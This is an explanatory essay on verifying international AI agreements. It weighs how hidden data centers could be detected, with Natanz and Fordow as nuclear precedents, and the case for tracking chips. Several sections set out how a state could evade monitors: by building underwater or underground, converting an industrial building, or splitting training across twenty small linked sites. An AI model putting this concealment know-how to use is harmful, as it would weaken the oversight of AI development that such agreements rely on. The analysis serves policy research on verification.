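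A government searching for hidden data centers can trace payments that pass through banks that report to it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites a case in which an American bank's suspicious activity report uncovered an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of over $100 million. At the 2025 prices in the MIRI draft, 5,000 H100s would cost about $160 million. A front company that bought them abroad might trigger a similar report, but a government would not if it bought chips from a domestic manufacturer in its own currency and through its own banks.

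All of these methods work best against large computing clusters. Half of the algorithmic improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, according to research that Scher cites. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. A small team could therefore do much of the research for a forbidden model on hardware below the draft's 16-chip declaration limit, and only the final training run would need a site large enough to be worth searching for.

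### Natanz and Fordow

Iran's two enrichment plants are the best-known cases of outsiders finding large secret facilities. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building a nuclear site near Natanz. The source of its information is still disputed. The group described the site as a fuel factory, but that December outside analysts used satellite photographs to identify it as an enrichment plant. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first visited in February 2003. Work had begun around 2000, about two years before the group's announcement. Under the rules then in force, Iran did not have to report the site until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material.

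Iran's Fordow site lies under a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it on September 21, 2009, four days before the American, British and French leaders revealed it publicly. American officials said they had been watching it for years. Iran said the project began in 2007, but the IAEA saw signs of construction in satellite images from 2006, and of earlier activity between 2002 and 2004. The site therefore went unreported for at least two years and perhaps much longer.

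In both cases, governments learned of the plant before it had enriched any uranium, mainly through national intelligence or human sources. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from its own work.

A hidden data center could leave governments less time to respond than these nuclear plants did. Fordow did not start enriching uranium until more than two years after it was exposed, which left time for inspections, sanctions and negotiation. Building a data center from scratch takes about as long as these plants went unreported, but converting an existing building can be much faster. xAI got Colossus running in 122 days inside a former appliance factory. A forbidden training run could then finish within days of the chips being turned on.

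Uranium enrichment needs equipment and materials with few innocent uses, and it leaves traces. In 2003 the IAEA found particles of enriched uranium at a Tehran workshop that Iran had renovated before letting inspectors take samples. A finished AI model, by contrast, fits on a few hard drives, and training leaves no residue on the chips. Scher argues that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programs because data centers and chips are the only parts of an AI project with a notable physical footprint.

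Natanz and Fordow are also known because someone found them. We don't know how many secret sites went undetected, so these two cases don't give a detection rate.

### Combining the methods

If several methods work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the chance that all of them fail:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Three methods that each find a site half the time would together find it

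1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 87.5%

of the time. This is why Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, recommend combining imperfect tools, and why Koopmanschap and Barten want to pair satellites with power data, which they describe as independent.

They are independent in the sense that one measures buildings and the other measures electricity. Their failures are not, because the same owner is trying to defeat both. Suppose half of all owners are careless, and each method catches them 90% of the time. The other half are careful, and each method catches them only 10% of the time. Each method still has an average success rate of 50%, but the combined chances are now

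careless owner: 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%

careful owner: 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

average: 63.5%.

The numbers are invented, but for any such split between owners, adding methods mostly raises the chance of catching the careless ones, and a state that has decided to hide a data center from its main rival is unlikely to be careless.

Hiding a site from one detection method can make it easier to find by another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that an owner who builds underwater to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and its employees could reveal the project. Generating power on site removes the load from the grid but brings in fuel trucks. A searcher does best by combining methods that are hard to evade at the same time, so satellites and informants are probably a better pair than satellites and grid data.

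Two methods can also produce the same false alarm. A cold store has a lot of cooling equipment and draws steady power, so if analysts mistook it for a data center because of the cooling equipment, power data would often seem to confirm the mistake. Human reports can also mislead. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one informant, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied.

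### Looking inside

Even good evidence gathered from outside a site usually has a possible innocent explanation. A building with heavy cooling, a flat 10 MW load and a shell company as its owner could be a bitcoin mine. An intercepted message or a trusted informant might settle the question for the government that has it, but that government may not be willing to reveal its source. Inspectors who found racks of AI chips inside the building would settle the question for everyone else too.

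Inspectors have to arrive quickly because the chips can be moved. Eight H100s come in a server that weighs about 130 kilograms, so 5,000 of them weigh around 80 tonnes and would fit on a few trucks. The cooling and power supply would take longer to remove, and inspectors might reasonably ask why an empty hall needed 6 MW. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the usual model for challenge inspections, lets a host keep inspectors outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. The 24 hours in the MIRI draft would leave much less time to clear a building.

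The convention lets any member demand such an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right. Members have held back even though the voting rule favors the accuser, since an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. The MIRI draft's consensus rule favors the accused, so states may be even more reluctant to request inspections under it.

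A host can also refuse. An agreement could treat refusal as evidence of a violation, an approach that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* traces to nuclear non-proliferation. North Korea refused the IAEA's special inspection in February 1993 and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments took the refusal as evidence of a violation, but the inspectors never established how much plutonium North Korea had made.

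## How well could a determined state hide one?

States can request inspections only of sites they already suspect, so a government that wants to cheat will try to keep its data center from attracting suspicion. Estimates vary on how large a site it could hide. Epoch AI considers gigawatt-scale construction hard to keep secret. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips, and could link twenty such clusters to train one model. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

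Much of this disagreement is about size. Epoch AI's claim is about a gigawatt, more than 150 times the 6 MW that Scher and Thiergart's 5,000 chips would draw, so both claims can be true. The range in dispute is roughly 10 to 100 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites, aircraft and power records can each reveal a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents if nobody hides it. Against active concealment, they rate each method as only partly effective at that size and ineffective at 10,000. They based these ratings on judgment because they have no data on concealed sites, and they say they have not investigated active concealment enough.

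Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Even if a government had a 90% chance of finding such a site, it still couldn't rule out that one existed.

### When each kind of site is most visible

A monitor needs to know both when and where to look. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) compares underwater sites with underground ones and with data centers in ordinary industrial buildings.

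They consider the industrial building the easiest of the three for a violator. Its equipment arrives in ordinary shipments, its workers attract no attention, and there is little unusual construction to photograph. The building is most visible once the chips are running and giving off heat, although factories and refrigerated warehouses give off heat too. Because the chips are expensive, the owner will probably run them for months, which gives a monitor many chances to look.

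An underground site is most visible while its builders are digging. A hall of 2,000 square meters, enough for 10 MW, and 6 meters high would produce

2,000 × 6 = 12,000 cubic meters of rock,

or about 30,000 tonnes, roughly a thousand truckloads. Satellites can see a pile that size, but they may not be able to tell it from the waste of a mine or a road tunnel. An existing mine may need little new digging.

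Once the site is running, it still has to release heat, and staff still have to enter it. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up vibrations from underground fans and compressors, and other instruments can detect electromagnetic emissions. Koopmanschap and Barten note that these sensors have to be near the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a country. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that an owner might be able to suppress the vibrations.

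### Under the sea

Companies have already put small data centers on the seabed. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a steel capsule that drew 240 kW off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates capsules off Hainan. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 MW, or roughly 600 to 800 capsules the size of Microsoft's. They assume 2 MW capsules, which are larger than any underwater unit that outsiders have verified. Even at that size, the chips would need 75 to 100 capsules.

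Teague and colleagues think engineers could supply the power and cooling with existing technology. Repairs are a much bigger problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Many common repairs, such as reseating a network connector or cleaning a fiber, have to be done by hand. Microsoft's servers failed about an eighth as often underwater as on land, partly because their capsule was filled with dry nitrogen. But the nitrogen wouldn't prevent failures in the optical links. A state could install a lot of spare equipment and accept a much slower schedule.

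Thermal cameras are unlikely to find such a site once it is running, except in shallow, calm water. Teague and colleagues calculate that 150 MW of heat would warm calm water 35 meters deep by about 0.7°C, or by about 2.4°C in summer, when only the top 10 meters mix. Sea surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5°C even in steadier regions, and ordinary coastal currents would usually spread the heat until the warming was smaller than this natural variation. SatVu's HotSat-2 takes sharp images, but not in the pair of infrared bands that analysts need to measure absolute sea temperature. The satellites that record those bands have much coarser resolution.

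Underwater microphones do slightly better. The transformers in an underwater cluster would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the power supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that a listening buoy would need to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers to detect the hum, which probably means inside the host's territorial sea, 22 kilometers wide. Their loudness estimate could be off by 15 decibels in either direction, so the range is very uncertain. The American network that tracked Soviet submarines could detect sounds from much farther away, but it relied on a layer of the deep ocean that carries sound over long distances.

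The hum of an underwater data center would be weak evidence of one, because ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations make the same sound. To identify a data center, a monitor would probably have to send an underwater drone to map the seabed with sonar. Teague and colleagues think an agreement would need to permit such surveys explicitly.

Photographs and radar can show people building and servicing the capsules, though not the capsules themselves once they are underwater. Between 14 and 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which need the same kind of pressure-resistant hull as the capsules. About 60 ships worldwide can lay or repair submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can install the heavy power cables that a large cluster needs. Merchant ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help identify those that stop broadcasting. Fishing and sanctions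 investigators already use this technique.

Teague and colleagues expect monitors to have their best chance of detecting an underwater data center during construction, and another chance whenever ships return for repairs. During construction, monitors would miss a cable laid before monitoring began, and might miss one that looked like part of a commercial project. They conclude that a state would find it much harder to cheat underwater than underground or in an industrial building. This makes underwater data centers less worrying than their use as the extreme example in the literature suggests.

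### Twenty small sites

Distributed training would let a state avoid building one conspicuous site. In the usual approach, each site holds a copy of the model and trains it on different data, and the sites regularly combine what their copies have learned.

The amount of traffic between sites depends on how often they do this. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes, and each takes up two bytes. One full update is then 200 gigabytes. If a site sent one every 10 seconds, it would need

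200 gigabytes ÷ 10 seconds = 20 gigabytes per second,

or 160 gigabits per second. If it sent one every 1,000 seconds, it would need 1.6 gigabits per second, which is much easier to mistake for ordinary business traffic. Researchers have developed methods that combine updates less often, mainly so that developers can use slower connections.

Developers can train large models across distant sites if they have excellent networks. By 2023, Google had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers with fast private links between them. Scher and Thiergart cite an outside estimate that it used 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to work on the same training jobs. The evidence that training works over slow connections comes from smaller projects. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect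 trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers across three continents, using about 6 × 10^22 operations, or 6% of the training limit in the MIRI draft.

Scher and Thiergart say their forecast rests on a cursory understanding of this research. They suggest a state could accept a penalty of, say, 30%. At the chip prices in the MIRI draft, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.2 billion, so a 30% penalty would add roughly $1 billion.

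Splitting a project also gives monitors more sites to find. If they had a 10% chance of finding each site, and the chances were independent, their chance of finding at least one of twenty would be

1 − 0.9^20 = 88%.

The real figure would probably be lower, because one government would hide all twenty in similar ways, and a method that missed one would tend to miss the others. But finding one could expose the suppliers and staff behind the rest. Even if each cluster is easy to hide, as Scher and Thiergart argue, some of the twenty might still be found.

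How much a violator gains by linking sites also depends on the agreement. Under the MIRI draft, one site of 5,000 chips could break the training limit in less than a week, so the violator wouldn't need to link it to the other nineteen. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that prohibit only runs above 10^27 operations. One site of 5,000 H100s would need about 16 years to reach that limit, but twenty linked sites could reach it in about ten months, or a little over a year with the 30% penalty. Under a stricter limit, monitors would therefore have to find single small sites as well as linked networks.

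### The case for tracking chips

Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitors should focus on AI chips rather than data centers. They argue that small clusters can escape notice, that the chips are what an agreement regulates, and that few factories can make them.

Scher and Thiergart's point about small clusters is persuasive for a 6 MW site, which gives satellite and power analysts little evidence. Some new chips need liquid cooling, which might look different from outside, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a capable state could disguise the difference. They add that a state can hide 5,000 chips only if it has them. Chip tracking could keep the state from getting them without anyone having to find the building.

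Tracking AI chips also spares inspectors from visiting sites that have nothing to do with AI. An agreement covering every data center above 5 MW would include hundreds or thousands of sites, some of which run classified government networks. Inspectors would spend their visits checking for AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that work other than AI used more than 80% of data centers' electricity. AI's share has grown since, which weakens this argument but doesn't refute it.

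"AI chip" is also hard to define. The United States had to revise the definition in its export rules. Scher and Thiergart warn that people might one day pool gaming processors for a large training run, and that a system that tracked only data center chips would miss them. But they think whistleblowers or intelligence services would probably notice anyone trying to gather that many consumer chips.

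The small number of factories is the best argument for tracking. AI chip production depends on fewer than 20 fabrication plants, by Scher and Thiergart's count. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret plant for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. If simpler chips eventually become good enough for a violation, a secret plant might become feasible, but it would still be easier to find than the small data centers it supplied.

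Smuggling shows that controlling the factories isn't enough. The chips that Epoch AI counts as smuggled into China came from the same few factories. C4ADS found restricted chips bundled into multimillion-dollar contracts that passed through companies without the proper credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defense industry. An agreement could do better than export controls if inspectors followed each chip to its destination and both governments cooperated. Still, the smuggling suggests that monitors should worry more about resale than manufacture.

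Tracking can't account for chips sold before it began, and any chips that monitors failed to trace at the start would remain a danger until they stopped working. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart urged governments to start early by tracking H100 resales throughout 2025. They also suggested tax incentives for small owners to move their chips into large shared data centers, and advised against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, where inspectors would struggle to get in.

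The report concludes that agreements would benefit from monitoring data centers too, and that monitoring data centers alone may be enough for domestic regulation, where violators are less capable.

### Why the target keeps shrinking

The two annual rates in Scher and Thiergart's report, about 3 times for algorithms and 1.6 times for computing per watt, compound. Together they reduce the power needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of

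3 × 1.6 = 4.8 per year.

For a model that first takes 100,000 H100s to train, the two rates imply:

| Years later | H100-equivalents needed | Power with the newest chips | Power with the original chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 130 MW | 130 MW |
| 1 | 33,000 | 27 MW | 43 MW |
| 2 | 11,000 | 5.6 MW | 14 MW |
| 3 | 3,700 | 1.2 MW | 4.8 MW |

With the newest chips, the site's power draw drops below 10 MW after about 20 months. Open research has not shown reliable detection of sites smaller than that. Tracking would limit how many chips a state could hide, but even if it kept new chips out of the violator's hands, it would delay the drop below 10 MW by only about eight months, to about 28 months.

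Both rates describe progress up to 2024, so the table illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast from today. Scher and Thiergart expected algorithms to improve faster once AI took over more of the research. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, double the rate used here, the power needed by a site with the newest chips would drop below 10 MW after about 14 months.

The gains may be less useful to a small hidden cluster than the table suggests. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, invited discussion of its latest one, and a participant claimed, without giving a source, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If so, a small cluster would miss out on some of the gains.

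Scher and Thiergart point out that declared developers with far more computing power can use the same efficiency improvements, so they may keep the most capable models. An agreement meant to keep any one state from getting ahead could therefore still work despite some hidden chips. But if the goal is to stop anyone from building a model above a fixed level of danger, the states monitoring the agreement have to find smaller and smaller sites as efficiency improves.

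### A secret project in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, relies on keeping the declared projects ahead of any hidden ones. Its "Plan A" is a recommendation written as a story in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. In the story, all AI research becomes public, and companies around the world advance slowly together.

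Plan A begins by finding the chips that already exist. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the plan's supplement on secret projects estimates that governments could find 98.5% of them, because most are in giant data centers and many of the others can be traced through sales records. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, write that about 99% of the chips are in large sites that owners could declare.

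The scenario also estimates how much of the world's AI computing power China could divert without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumes that China starts a year before the agreement and that the United States enforces the rules competently. The 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4%. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that monitors later find the project.

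In the branch of the story where China cheats, its secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a third of that median. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of those go to AI research. The authors think monitors would very probably detect a project of this size, though this is their judgment rather than a calculated probability. They are more confident that no secret project would remain by 2040, because they expect lie detectors and privacy-preserving ways to check AI work to improve.

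Five hundred thousand H100s would draw at least 500 MW, although the chips of 2029 should need much less. A single site with that many H100s would be well above the range that Koopmanschap and Barten worry about. The chips would be much harder to find if they were spread over a hundred sites. The number is plausible, since it is smaller than Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. But those smuggled chips have many owners, and a secret project would have to gather its own without leaving evidence.

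Plan A predicts that a secret project would progress slowly even if nobody found it. It treats computing power as a key driver of AI progress, and the declared projects would have about 200 times as much for research. The secret project could still benefit from reading about every new algorithm in public research. Plan A therefore proposes slowing algorithmic progress and having the declared projects advance mainly by adding chips, which a secret project can't copy.

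A hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would be slow only relative to the declared projects. At 40% utilization, its chips would perform 2 × 10^20 operations per second, so they could pass the MIRI draft's training limit in about 83 minutes and reach 10^27 operations in 58 days. A project that would be tolerable under Plan A would be disastrous for an agreement built on a fixed limit. It would also matter more if governments dismantled most of the world's AI chips, since the hidden chips would be a much larger share of those remaining.

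One critic in the AI Futures Project discussion argued that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that limits on giant data centers would then protect no one. The critic wanted to restrict the sharing of AI research and keep Chinese and American officials constantly present in each other's laboratories. The project replied that the criticism was overstated, because Plan A includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress, and warned that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Another participant pointed out that the critic's proposal would give both governments the dangerous algorithm, which each could then run on hidden chips.

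Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its computing power, as well as the inspectors and the monitoring equipment. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary verification systems don't exist yet, and core work on them has not started or is behind schedule. Even if the declarations covered 99% of the world's AI computing power, as the plan intends, the missing 1% would be 2 million of 200 million H100-equivalents, enough for four secret projects like the one in the scenario.
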